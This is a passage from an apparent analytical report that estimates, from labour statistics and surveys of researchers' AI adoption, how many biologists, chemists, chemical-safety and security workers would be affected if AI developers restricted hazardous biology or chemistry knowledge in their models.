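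King's College London counted laboratories, not staff. As a rough guide, the registered American organisations have an average of 39 cleared people each. At that average, 51 laboratories would employ about 2,000 people. Sites vary a great deal in size. Of the 46 level 4 laboratories whose size is known, including some not yet open, 22 have less than 200 square metres of floor space and nine have more than 1,000.

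The laboratory count also allows a crude estimate of how many people worldwide do work that would need clearance in the United States. North America has 30 of the 106 operating laboratories. If cleared staff were distributed in the same proportion, the world would have about 8,902 × 106/30, or 31,000. This is somewhat low because the 30 laboratories include Canada's, but the 8,902 staff do not. A more serious problem is that much work on select agents takes place at ordinary level 3. Of the 230 American organisations, 181 have approval for level 3 and only eight for level 4. Nobody has a comparable list of ordinary level 3 laboratories for the whole world, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few tens of thousands of people.

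Biosafety professionals, who assess the risks of experiments and decide what precautions a laboratory needs, are harder to count. The US occupational classification groups them with general health and safety specialists. The 2023 essay *Biosafety Needs to Redefine Itself as a Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a shortage of such staff but gives no headcount. Each registered organisation has to name an official responsible for its select agents, which suggests at least a few hundred people, and many universities without select agents also employ biosafety officers. A plausible guess for the United States is in the low thousands.

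Few people handle dangerous pathogens, but a large part of what they ask an assistant may be in scope. The essay's examples include how long a culture remains hazardous after scientists use a modified virus to carry genes into cells, and how long different materials need in a steam steriliser to kill the pathogens in them. An assistant that has lost its knowledge of virology would be little help with the first question.

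| Group | Estimate | Date and unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in all fields, world | 8.85 million | 2018, full-time equivalents | UNESCO, in NACOSTI |
| Researchers in all fields, world | 10–11 million | 2021, full-time equivalents | Density in Medipol University, multiplied by population |
| Life scientists, world | 2–4 million | 2021, people | Assumed share of 15–30% and assumed working time |
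| Handlers of select agents, world | A few tens of thousands | 2023–2024, people | US clearances scaled by laboratories |
| People cleared for select agents, US | 8,902 | End of 2024, people | Federal Select Agent Program |
| Staff of level 4 laboratories, world | About 2,000 | 2023–2024, people | 51 laboratories in King's College London, at 39 people each |

### Who needs the knowledge without handling the agent

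A scientist can need detailed knowledge of a pathogen without handling it. Vaccine designers often work with a virus's genetic sequence or a single harmless protein from it. Epidemiologists model how a disease spreads, and companies that make DNA to order employ people to check whether a customer's sequence belongs to something dangerous. Gene therapists use disabled viruses to deliver genes, so they need to know how viruses enter cells and avoid the immune system, topics that a filter for hazardous virology could also remove. Students have to learn the subject before they get clearance. A model that knew less about pathogens would be less useful to all these people, and few of them would be counted among the 8,902.

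But most life scientists, such as ecologists who count seabirds, neuroscientists who record from mouse brains and breeders of drought-resistant wheat, have little reason to ask how a virus becomes more transmissible. Using the full 2 to 4 million for *W* with a virologist's share of in-scope questions would repeat the mistake of treating every security worker as a penetration tester.

The size of the group in between is a guess based partly on job statistics. The 20,000 American microbiologists are about 4% of the 545,000 people in the industry count. The same share of 2 million life scientists worldwide would be 80,000 people. This is a cautious lower figure because the job titles miss professors, students and many immunologists. If 15% of life scientists regularly need to know how pathogens or toxins work, including those in vaccine research, gene therapy and infectious disease, the upper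 figure would be 600,000 out of 4 million. This range is very roughly 3 to 20 times the number of people who handle select agents.

The scope of the developer's restrictions can change the figure more than any error in the headcounts. If a filter removed only methods for making pathogens more dangerous, the people who regularly need that knowledge might be fewer than those who handle select agents. The range of 80,000 to 600,000 fits a restriction on virology, dangerous bacteria and toxins in general. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 cover much of biology. With restrictions that broad, *W* approaches the full 2 to 4 million, plus the technicians and diagnostic staff not counted in the research statistics.

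## Counting chemists and chemical-safety workers

Many people handle chemical safety as part of another job, so no occupation code covers it. In a paint factory, a chemist may choose a less toxic solvent, an engineer designs the ventilation, a safety manager trains the operators, and a shift supervisor decides what to do when a drum leaks. A labour survey gives each of them one code, and only the safety manager's relates to safety. Occupation codes also fit cybersecurity badly, but that field at least has one code of its own. The number of workers, *W*, is therefore even harder to establish for chemical safety than for cybersecurity or biology.

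### The occupations that share the work

Chemists held about 84,900 jobs in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chemists and Materials Scientists*. Chemical manufacturing had only 33% of these jobs, research companies 16%, testing laboratories 11%, the federal government 6%, and state and local governments 6%. How much a chemist needs to know about poisons depends on the specialty. A forensic chemist may have to identify a poison in a blood sample, while a chemist who develops plastic packaging may never ask about poisons. Some medicinal chemists work on Alzheimer's drugs that block the same enzyme as nerve agents, though with much milder effects.

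Toxicologists, who study how substances harm living things, need such knowledge most consistently. They have no separate code in the US statistics, and most count as medical scientists, a group of about 172,000.

Process-safety engineers work out how a chemical plant could leak, burn or explode, and design it to prevent that. Some of the substances they deal with have been used as weapons. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for polyurethane foam. These engineers may count as chemical engineers or as health and safety engineers, a category that also includes people who design guards for machinery.

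Occupational hygienists measure what workers breathe in and touch, and decide how to reduce it. US statistics combine them with other occupational health and safety specialists, who also deal with falls, noise and heavy lifting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Health and Safety Specialists and Technicians* lists their workplaces as including offices, factories and construction sites, where falls from scaffolding are usually a bigger concern than toxic gases.

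The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hazardous Materials Removal Workers* describes a job that consists largely of clearing asbestos, lead and radioactive waste, not responding to chemical spills. The first people to deal with an overturned chlorine tanker are often firefighters with special training, who count as firefighters in the statistics. Regulators are just as hard to identify, because some are counted as chemists or environmental scientists and others are among the 417,000 compliance officers, many of whom check banks or employment practices.

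The smallest group works at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and would probably have the highest share of in-scope questions. The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and its inspectors visit chemical plants to check what governments have declared. CBRNE Central's directory entry, *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, gives a staff of about 500, including nearly 200 inspectors. It lists 190 member states, but there are now 193, so its staff figures are probably more than ten years old.

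The inspection figures are more recent. A statement by the Indian delegation to the OPCW, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), gives 210 planned industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The 2027 figure matches the usual yearly number before the COVID-19 pandemic. These figures can't be converted into a headcount because inspectors travel in teams and have other duties. But even if the number of inspectors had doubled since the directory entry, a few hundred people would hardly change *W*.

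### The American counts

The latest figures for most of these occupations are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which covers May 2025.

| Occupation | US employees, May 2025 | Who else the category includes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 82,770 | Chemists who rarely deal with highly toxic substances |
| Chemical technicians | 57,540 | Staff who run routine quality tests |
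| Chemical engineers | 21,070 | Designers of ordinary production processes |
| Health and safety engineers | 21,450 | Specialists in machinery and fire protection |
| Occupational health and safety specialists | 140,610 | Safety staff in construction, offices and transport |
| Occupational health and safety technicians | 30,590 | The same |
| Hazardous materials removal workers | 51,710 | Asbestos and lead removers |
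| All seven | 405,740 | |

These numbers come from the bureau's employer survey, which combines six rounds of answers collected over three years, so the figures for May 2025 are partly based on answers from late 2022. The survey leaves out self-employed people, such as toxicologists who work as consultants. It also leaves out military occupations, although soldiers trained in chemical defence are among the people most likely to ask about nerve agents.

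Other official counts of the same occupations are somewhat higher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Health and Safety Engineers* gives 23,800 jobs for 2024, 11% more than the survey's figure for 2025. The bureau's career guide gives 84,900 jobs for chemists, only 3% more than the survey's figure for the same year.

Differences of this size matter little here. The right-hand column of the table is a much larger source of error, because the survey doesn't record what share of each occupation works with toxic chemicals.

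### Why industry totals are misleading

Most people who work in the chemical industry are not chemists, so the industry's total employment, though easy to find, is a poor substitute for a count of chemists. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chemical Manufacturing*, the American industry, including drug makers, had about 906,900 employees in October 2026. In 2025 it employed only 27,530 chemists and 17,600 chemical technicians, together about 5% of that total. It has more than twice as many people filling and packaging products (57,400) as it has chemists, and 124,330 who operate chemical equipment. The rest include drivers, accountants and sales staff.

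Using the whole industry as *W* would therefore overstate the number of chemists and technicians in it by a factor of 20. It would overstate the number of people who regularly ask about toxic agents by even more, since most of the industry's chemists work on things like detergents, coatings and medicines. But the industry total also leaves out the two-thirds of American chemists who work elsewhere.

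Some equipment operators need to know about toxic substances, for instance which cleaning agents release chlorine when mixed. A restriction would affect these operators if it covered such everyday hazards, but not if it covered only the manufacture of chemical weapons.

World totals can be even more misleading. Oxford Economics' *The Global Chemical Industry* (2019), a study for the industry's international association, estimated that chemical companies directly employed 15 million people in 2017, not counting drug makers and oil refineries. Its headline figure was 120 million jobs. The other 105 million are at suppliers, such as mines and wholesalers, or depend on what all these workers spend, for example in shops and restaurants.

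### Figures from other countries

The International Labour Organization maintains a standard classification of occupations, which Eurostat uses in its labour force survey and India follows in its own codes. Its most detailed level has separate groups for chemists and chemical engineers, and a third group that combines occupational hygienists with environmental health staff. Published tables often stop one or two levels higher, and even one level up, chemists are grouped with physicists, meteorologists and geologists, and hygienists with dentists, pharmacists and physiotherapists. Britain has its own classification, with one code for chemical scientists and another for health and safety managers and officers. Like its American counterpart, the second code is too broad because it includes safety staff from every industry.

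Membership lists from professional associations can distinguish hygienists and toxicologists from the occupations that official statistics group with them. But these lists are at best a rough guide to the size of a profession, because many practitioners never join, some members are students or retired, and one person may belong to both a national and an international body.

Employment in the chemical industry is easier to compare between countries. Cefic, the European industry's association, puts it at 1.2 million people in the European Union. For the rest of the world, the Oxford Economics estimates for 2017 can be used to compare jobs with value added, which is companies' sales minus the cost of what they buy from suppliers.

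| Region | Jobs (millions) | Value added ($ billion) | Value added per worker ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8.7 | 331 | 38,000 |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | 2.5 | 229 | 92,000 |
| Europe | 1.6 | 185 | 113,000 |
| North America | 0.6 | 235 | 386,000 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.6 | 54 | 92,000 |
| Africa and the Middle East | 0.6 | 62 | 109,000 |
| World | 15 | 1,098 | 75,000 |

The second row includes India. North America has 21% of the world's value added but only 4% of its jobs, and a North American worker produces about ten times as much value as a Chinese one. Part of the difference may be an artefact. Oxford Economics points out that the employment data exclude contract workers, and that American chemical companies use more of them than companies elsewhere do.

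### Scaling American chemists to the world

The usual way to get a world total from a national count is to divide it by the country's share of the industry:

$$\text{chemists worldwide} \approx \frac{\text{chemists in the US}}{\text{US share of the world's chemical industry}}$$

The estimate depends on how North America's share is measured. Dividing 82,770 by the region's share of value added (0.21) gives about 390,000 chemists, while dividing by its share of jobs (0.04) gives about 2.1 million, more than five times as many.

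Dividing by the share of value added probably gives too low a number, because it assumes that a Chinese company employs as many chemists per dollar of value added as an American one. The Chinese company probably employs more, since it employs more people of nearly every kind. Dividing by the share of jobs gives 2.1 million, which is probably too high, because it assumes that chemists make up the same proportion of staff everywhere. In a plant with little automation, operators and packers probably make up more of the workforce and chemists less. The 2.1 million would also equal about a fifth of the world's researchers in all fields, although many chemists do routine testing and aren't researchers.

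The geometric mean of the two results, about 900,000, is a middle estimate. The choice of measure alone could make it too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Both results are also slightly too low because the North American shares include Canada but the count of chemists doesn't. The shares date from 2017, and the industry has been moving to Asia for years. According to Cefic, China's share of world chemical sales rose from 24% in 2009 to 46% in 2024. If North America's share of value added has fallen to, say, 18% since 2017, the lower estimate rises from 390,000 to 460,000.

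A subtler problem is that the American count includes drug makers' chemists, while the regional shares exclude the drug industry. An estimate based on staff proportions shows how much such choices matter. Chemists make up 3% of employees in American chemical manufacturing, and the same proportion of 15 million would be about 455,000. If those chemists were a third of the world's total, as in the United States, there would be about 1.4 million chemists worldwide. That is within the range, but a third lower than the estimate based on the share of jobs.

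The United States is an unusually poor starting point for this kind of scaling because its value added per worker is so far from the world average. Europe's is only 1.5 times the average, so scaling a European count of chemists both ways would give results that differ by about 50% instead of a factor of five.

### A narrow and a wide figure

The wide figure for the United States is about 410,000 people, the total for the seven occupations that include chemical-safety work. This is a count of everyone in those occupations, whether or not they do that work. Scaling it to the world in the same two ways as the figure for chemists gives a range of 1.9 million to 10 million. This range is less reliable than the one for chemists, because health and safety specialists work in every industry and their numbers needn't depend on the size of the chemical industry.

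The narrow figure covers people who regularly need to know how highly toxic chemicals act, form or escape, and it depends on guessed shares. If this describes 10% of chemists, chemical engineers, health and safety engineers, and occupational health and safety specialists, and if 5% of medical scientists are toxicologists, the total is 8,300 + 2,100 + 2,100 + 14,100 + 8,600, or about 35,000 Americans. It excludes technicians and removal workers, on the assumption that most of them follow procedures someone else wrote, and it also excludes firefighters. Halving all the shares would give about 18,000 people, and doubling them would give about 70,000.

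| Figure | People | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, US | About 410,000 | Counted, May 2025 |
| Wide, world | 1.9–10 million | Scaled from the US count |
| Narrow, US | About 35,000 (18,000–70,000) | Guessed shares of counted occupations |
| Narrow, world | 170,000–880,000 | Guessed, then scaled |

The narrow world range covers only the error from scaling up the central guess of 35,000. Including the uncertainty in the guessed shares widens it to roughly 80,000 to 1.8 million. An adoption rate from a survey of safety staff in general applies to the wide figure, because most of the people it reaches seldom deal with highly toxic chemicals. If a developer restricted only nerve agent synthesis, even the narrow figure would be too high, since a hygienist can protect workers from a pesticide without knowing how to make it.

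## Surveys of AI use among researchers

Publishers, journals and scientific societies have surveyed researchers about AI many times since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there is more direct evidence for the adoption rate, *a*, than for most of the headcounts. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of researchers who use AI ranges from 58% to 87%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what each survey counted as use and in who chose to answer. Most of the headline rates combine use for help with writing and use for questions about science.

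### Wiley's two adoption rates

In August 2025, the academic publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers worldwide for its ExplanAItions series. Its press release, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025), reports that 84% used AI tools, up from 57% in 2024. The full report, *ExplanAItions 2025* (2025), defines this as use for any aspect of their work. The share who used AI for research or publication tasks rose from 45% to 62%.

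The narrower figure, 62%, is the better value for *a* because it leaves out the 22% of respondents who used AI at work but not for research, perhaps for emails, lecture slides or travel claims. Most biologists in that group would hardly notice if a developer removed virology from the model. A few would, such as a lecturer who asks how a toxin works while preparing a class, so 62% may be slightly too low. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026) reports a similar gap among software-engineering researchers, of whom 74% used generative AI for research and another 11% used it only for other purposes.

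Wiley advertised its 2024 study as drawing on nearly 5,000 researchers, but *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025) lists two surveys, one with 1,043 responses in March and April and one with 4,946 in August and September. The 45% figure comes from the smaller, earlier survey, according to the Nature article quoted in *How Are Researchers Using AI?* (Price, 2025). The rise to 62% therefore took about 16 months, not 12 as the foreword to Wiley's 2025 report implies. Sampling error is about three percentage points for the earlier survey and two for the 2025 one, so chance can't explain the 17-point rise. A different mix of countries, ages or fields could explain part of it.

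The mix of countries probably has only a small effect on the result. In 2024, 59% of researchers in China and 57% in Germany used AI for research, compared with 44% elsewhere. China has roughly a fifth of the world's researchers and Germany a twentieth. Weighting the three rates by these shares gives 48%, three points above the published figure. This weighting doesn't correct for countries where very few people answered.

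Life scientists were the most cautious group in the 2024 data. Only 27% wanted to be early adopters of AI, compared with 34% of all respondents and 44% of computer scientists. But they had used AI to conduct or write up research about as often as people in other fields, so their caution is not a good reason to assume a lower *a* for biologists.

### Ever, monthly, weekly or daily

Adoption rates for the same group vary widely with the frequency and purpose of use being measured. PolicyViz (2026) describes a survey of 322 members of an American association of policy researchers, conducted in April and May 2026. In the past year, 84% had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis. Nearly two-thirds used one at least weekly, and a third used one daily. In Wiley's first survey of 2024, 81% of respondents had used ChatGPT for personal or professional purposes, almost twice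 the share who had used AI to help with research.

Reported AI use also depends on which tools a survey counts. Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,300 researchers in 2024 and found that 76% used an AI tool in their research, but this included machine translation, the most common type, and only 43% used chatbots.

Other publishers' surveys differ in how much use they count. Elsevier's 2025 survey of 3,200 researchers found that 58% used AI, according to *Elsevier reports*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Cursor. Company researchers, whom author lists tend to miss, may not be very different. SelectScience's *New Elsevier survey finds one in three corporate researchers have not yet used AI at work* reported that a third of them had not yet done so. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), of the publisher Springer Nature, describe another 2025 survey, in which 69% of more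 than 1,000 researchers used AI tools "frequently or occasionally" in research or publishing. In March 2026 Springer Nature asked 10,480 researchers in 117 countries about particular tasks. Its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports that nearly 50% frequently used AI for gathering information and editing.

The number of researchers counted as AI users depends on how often they must use the tools to be counted. In September 2023 the journal Nature asked researchers how often they used tools such as ChatGPT, Midjourney and LLaMA, or products built on them, at work. Dorta-González, López-Puig and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,649 answers in *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work*. Of the respondents, 33% had never used such tools, 27% had used them only a few times, 22% used them occasionally,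 11% used them more than once a week and 6% used them every day.

In 2026, Nature asked 1,907 scientists how often they used AI tools in their research, and 34% answered never, 15% monthly, 26% weekly and 25% daily. Compared with an earlier poll, the share who never use AI had barely changed, but the share who use it at least weekly had risen from 17% to 51%. The comparison is only approximate because the two polls recruited people differently and the earlier one asked about work rather than research.

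If a daily user uses AI five days a week, someone who uses it "more than once a week" two days, a weekly user one day, and a monthly or occasional user a quarter of a day, then as a rough estimate, a hundred researchers would have used AI on about 60 person-days a week in 2023 and 155 in 2026. Daily users would account for four-fifths of the 2026 total. A count of people who had ever used AI would not have shown this growth.

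For the same reason, *a* has to describe the same people as *q*, the number of questions an average user asks per week. The 2026 poll supports an *a* of 66% if *q* is an average over all users, including those who open an assistant once a month, and 51% if *q* is an average over only those who use AI every week.

### Biologists, chemists and toxicologists

In February and March 2024, Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit that studies higher education, emailed a questionnaire to about 90,000 academics at American universities and colleges. It received 2,459 complete responses, 770 of them from biomedical researchers. Among the biomedical researchers, 63% had used generative AI in their research at some point. But when asked "Do you use generative AI in your own research?", 60% said no and only 7% said they used it regularly, so many had evidently tried it and stopped.

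The rate for everyone in biomedical laboratories was probably higher, because most of those surveyed were established academics. The median respondent across all fields had 20 years' experience. Younger researchers use AI more. In Springer Nature's 2026 survey, about 48% of people with less than three years' experience frequently used AI to gather information and to improve papers, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers also do much of the bench work, so a survey of professors may miss many of the people who ask AI about protocols.

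The Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents used AI in their research in March 2026, but only 63 people answered. Even if they were a random sample of microbiologists, the true rate could be from about 68% to 88%. The market-research firm BioInformatics' *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) in Life Science* (2025) reports a rate of 87% among 408 scientists.

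Nature's 2023 survey included 126 biologists, 304 biomedical and health researchers and 119 chemists. Dorta-González and colleagues compared each group's AI use with that of computer scientists, adjusting for career stage, workplace and other differences. None of the three groups used AI less often by a statistically significant margin, although the biomedical group's difference was close to significant. The groups were small enough that the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Still, these results and Wiley's finding on life scientists make a general rate for researchers a reasonable first estimate for biologists and chemists.

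SciPinion, a company that consults panels of scientific experts, polled toxicologists about their use of AI. Their comments are more useful than the poll's adoption figures. One respondent who reported using AI weekly mainly meant models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, which are not assistants. Another chose "daily" because word processors and Google searches now contain AI. A third chose "daily" because colleagues analysed molecular data with AI every day, but personally used it infrequently. All three would count as regular users in the results, although possibly none of them asks an assistant a question in a typical week.

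The evidence is clearer for scientists who write their own software, because the survey question covered only one activity. In July and August 2025, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who program, 264 of them in the life sciences, for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025). They asked, "How often do you use a genAI tool in your research-related programming?" The most common of the 760 answers was "sometimes". About as many people chose "most of the time" or "always" as had never tried such tools or had stopped using them. At least 623 of the 868 (72%) were users, since that many completed questions that only users saw. Almost all the respondents worked in the United States, and the researchers recruited them mainly through the University of Michigan and mailing lists for scientific programmers.

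### Who answers

Few of the people invited to these surveys take part. In 2023, Nature emailed more than 40,000 scientists, about 5% of whom responded, and also invited readers of its newsletter. Fewer than 3% of the academics Ithaka S+R emailed completed its questionnaire. For *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), Liao, Antoniak and colleagues emailed 107,346 published authors between November 2023 and April 2024 and analysed 816 responses, less than 1% of the number emailed. They found that 81% of respondents had used language models for at least one of six kinds of research task.

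People interested in AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Nearly half of Nature's 2023 respondents (48%) said their research directly involved studying or developing AI, and 40% of Liao and colleagues' respondents who named their field were computer scientists. If users are *k* times as likely to respond as non-users, the true adoption rate *a* follows from the observed rate *p*:

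$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *k* = 2, Wiley's 62% would shrink to 45%, and the 81% in Liao and colleagues' survey to 68%.

Nobody has measured *k*, but some evidence suggests it isn't very large in the better surveys. Dorta-González and colleagues estimated that people who study or develop AI scored about 12% higher on the five-point frequency scale than otherwise similar researchers. Since they made up about half the sample, removing the effect would lower the average score by only about 6%. This adjustment can't correct for people who are enthusiastic about AI but don't study it.

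Surveys that try to represent a whole population are a better check. In June 2024 the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two large German research organisations, invited all their employees to take part in one. The 6,215 researchers who responded were broadly representative of the two organisations, according to 190researchblog's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*. About 26% used AI tools at least daily and 22% never used them for work. The question covered AI of every kind, which raises the rates, but the result makes it unlikely that high figures elsewhere are mainly due to AI enthusiasts being more likely to respond. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues also cite a nationally representative survey of American academic scientists, in which 65% used AI tools in their research at least some of the time. That is close to Wiley's 62%, although junior scientists were under-represented.

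Commercial surveys deserve more suspicion. Research Solutions, which sells software to researchers, surveyed more than 400 professionals for a 2026 report. According to Knowledgespeak, 87% used AI at least weekly and 58% daily, compared with 51% and 25% in Nature's poll of the same year. BioInformatics recruits from a similarly unusual group. According to the description of the 2026 edition of its *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in the Life Sciences*, the respondents belong to a panel of scientists who have shown they are willing to take part in market research.

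Self-selection can also lower the reported rate. Nature publicised its 2026 poll on its website, on social media and in its newsletter, and nearly half of the respondents felt negative about AI. If critics who avoid AI were twice as likely to answer as users, the true share of users would be about 80%, not 66%. Some users may also hide their AI use from a publisher's survey, as some do from journals. Library Learning Space (2025) reports that, in a Nature poll of 5,000 researchers, those who had used AI to prepare manuscripts often said they hadn't disclosed it.

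The table lists the main results by date of fieldwork, or by year of publication where only that is known.

| Date | Source | Respondents | Definition of use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Nature, in Dorta-González and colleagues | 1,649 researchers | At work: ever; more than weekly | 67%; 17% |
| Nov 2023–Apr 2024 | Liao and colleagues | 816 published authors | Any of six research tasks, ever | 81% |
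| Feb–Mar 2024 | Ithaka S+R | 770 US biomedical researchers | In research: ever; regularly | 63%; 7% |
| Mar–Apr 2024 | Wiley, in Price | 1,043 researchers | To help with research | 45% |
| 2024 | Oxford University Press | Over 2,300 researchers | In research: any AI tool; chatbots | 76%; 43% |
| June 2024 | Max Planck and Fraunhofer, in 190researchblog | 6,215 researchers in Germany | Any AI tool at work: ever; daily | 78%; 26% |
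| 2025 | Elsevier, in Cursor | 3,200 researchers | Use of AI | 58% |
| 2025 | BioInformatics | 408 scientists | Work-related research tasks | 87% |
| July–Aug 2025 | O'Brien, Parker and colleagues | 868 scientists who program | Research programming | At least 72% |
| Aug 2025 | Wiley, in *ExplanAItions 2025* | 2,430 researchers | Any work; research or publication | 84%; 62% |
| Mar 2026 | Microbiology Society | 63 microbiologists | In research, currently | 79% |
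| Mar 2026 | Springer Nature | 10,480 researchers | Frequent, for information and editing | Nearly 50% |
| Apr–May 2026 | PolicyViz | 322 policy researchers | Past year; weekly; daily | 84%; nearly two-thirds; one-third |
| 2026 | Nature | 1,907 scientists | In research: at least monthly; weekly; daily | 66%; 51%; 25% |
| 2026 | Research Solutions, in Knowledgespeak | Over 400 professionals | Weekly; daily | 87%; 58% |

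A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that 60% to 80% of researchers use AI in their research at all. About half probably use it every week. The lower end of that range is close to Wiley's 2025 figure, and the upper end is close to the result for microbiologists.

### How much of the use is technical

Removal matters only when a good answer depends on the model's knowledge of the restricted subject, and much of researchers' AI use doesn't require that knowledge. In Wiley's first survey of 2024, the most common research uses were translation, proofreading and editing. Writing, editing and translating were still prominent in 2025, along with summarising large numbers of studies, according to a news article excerpted in Briefly's *AI is saving time and money in research*.

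Removing virology knowledge from a model has little effect on its use for editing, because the model can still correct the grammar of a paper on influenza. A classifier, however, may block the same request because of the paper's subject.

Programming help is technical, but most of it is also out of scope for restrictions on biology or chemistry.

Ithaka S+R asked about 15 tasks separately, which makes its survey the most useful here despite its age. Among the 770 biomedical researchers, 31% had used generative AI to check grammar, 25% to extract knowledge from scientific research, 22% for administrative tasks such as email, and 16% to find papers and other resources. Only 7% had used it to generate hypotheses and 6% to design experiments.

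Designing an experiment or generating a hypothesis clearly draws on a model's knowledge of biology. The 7% who had generated hypotheses are about a ninth of the 63% who had used generative AI in research. Extracting knowledge from research is a less clear case, because a user who supplies the paper also supplies much of the knowledge, and even a filtered model can use what it is given. If all of this use counted as technical, the share would be 25 out of 63, or 40% of users.

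The share has probably grown since then. In the Microbiology Society's survey, 51% of respondents, or about 65% of those who used AI in research, used it as a "reader", for instance to find or understand papers. Elsevier's survey also suggests growth. The most common use was finding recent research, at 61%, and 51% used AI to collect and summarise literature. These percentages presumably refer to AI users, since only 58% of respondents use AI at all. If so, about 30% of all researchers surveyed use AI to collect and summarise literature.

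Between a tenth and two-thirds of researchers who use AI therefore seem to use it for work that could draw on the AI's scientific knowledge. A third is a plausible middle value, though this is a judgement rather than a survey result. If 70% of researchers use AI, that would be a little under a quarter of all researchers. The proportion of biologists who ask AI about pathogens or toxins is smaller, because most life scientists work on other things.

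These figures are shares of researchers who use AI for technical work, and the share of their requests that are technical could be much lower. A virologist who asks an assistant to polish 20 paragraphs a week and asks about viral entry into cells once a month counts as a technical user in all these surveys, but only about one in 80 of those requests requires knowledge of virology. Usage logs, such as counts of ChatGPT messages by topic, are better evidence of the share of requests that are technical.

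## Surveys of AI use among security and chemical-safety practitioners

The largest survey of the security workforce seems to contradict the field's reputation for heavy AI use. ISC2 surveyed 16,029 practitioners in July and August 2025 and found that 28% had integrated AI security tools into their operations, 19% were testing them, and 22% were in the early stages of evaluating them. By comparison, 62% of the researchers in Wiley's August 2025 survey used AI for research or publication.

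Most of the difference probably arises because ISC2 asked about products that a security team had adopted rather than individual use. Its chart labels the answers as team adoption rates, and ISC2 (2026) later described the 28% as a share of respondents' organisations. An analyst may paste suspicious scripts into ChatGPT every day while working in a team that has adopted no AI products. The 28% is therefore probably much too low as a value for *a*, the share of people who use assistants.

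### Team tools and personal assistants

A smaller survey from two months earlier gave almost the same result. ISC2 (2025) found that 30% of 436 security professionals had integrated AI security tools and 42% were exploring or testing them. The press release headline gave this as 30% of professionals "already using AI tools", which sounds like a personal adoption rate. But the survey counted "AI-enabled security solutions" as well as generative AI, so software that flags unusual network traffic would count even though it isn't an assistant. The figure therefore includes some teams that have no assistant. It also misses people who use one on their own initiative.

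ISC2 recruited these respondents through its members' web page, and the subgroup results are unreliable. Adoption was 37% in organisations with more than 10,000 employees and 33% in those with 100 to 499, but only 20% in those with 500 to 2,499. If the respondents were spread evenly over the five size classes, each class would have about 87 people and a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points, so chance could explain much of the differences.

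Two other surveys separate formal integration from looser use. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) found that 79% of security operations centres (the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks) use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The difference includes analysts who use AI on their own initiative. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG, 77% of organisations had integrated AI into their security programmes, 24% fully and 53% partly. ISC2's 28% is close to the lower figure in both surveys. Growth since 2025 may explain some of the gap between 28% and nearly 80%, but the wording of the question alone can change the result by 40 to 50 points.

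### Surveys by SANS and ISACA

The SANS Institute, a security training company, also runs a survey on AI. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents were actively using AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. All 536 respondents worked for organisations that were already introducing AI or planning to. If a fifth of all organisations were doing neither, the rate across all organisations would be about 62%.

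The survey also has 14 commercial sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and several companies that sell AI security products (SANS Institute, 2026). Microsoft Copilot was the most widely used tool, at 53%, followed by ChatGPT at 42%. Copilot's lead is plausible because many employers already buy Microsoft's office software, but companies that sell AI benefit from a report that adoption is rising fast.

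The answers about generative AI are more useful for estimating *a*. In 41% of organisations, security staff used it under a strict policy, and in another 39% they used it informally, without a policy. A question about "integrated" tools could therefore easily miss almost half of this use. The most common tasks were analysing logs (56%), explaining threats (51%) and writing code (50%). Many teams also used it to write training materials (48%) and security policies (42%), which seldom requires knowing how to attack anything. A classifier could still block some of the log analysis, because a log of an attack may contain the attacker's code.

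Bromiley also reports that 61% of practitioners use AI in red teaming (simulating attacks on an organisation to test its defences), up from 33% a year earlier. The 61% figure is not a reliable adoption rate for penetration testers, because many respondents were presumably describing their colleagues' work. Their four most common jobs were security manager or director, administrator or analyst, architect, and analyst in a security operations centre. The benefit they cited most often was also defensive, with 61% saying that AI helped turn the findings of a test into a list of repairs.

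ISACA is a professional association for IT auditors and for risk and security staff. Its survey of more than 3,800 respondents found that, in security operations, 32% used AI for threat detection, 30% for endpoint security (protecting laptops, phones and servers) and 28% for automating routine tasks (ISACA, 2025). These rates are close to ISC2's, and they also describe use by security departments more than use by individuals.

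*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 37% of respondents used AI to automate threat detection and response in 2026, up eight points in a year. This figure probably describes Europe, because the rise implies 29% a year earlier, which matches the share that ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025) gives for its 740 European respondents, not the worldwide 32%. If so, the use of AI for routine automation in Europe also rose eight points, from 27% to 35%, while its use for endpoint security hardly changed.

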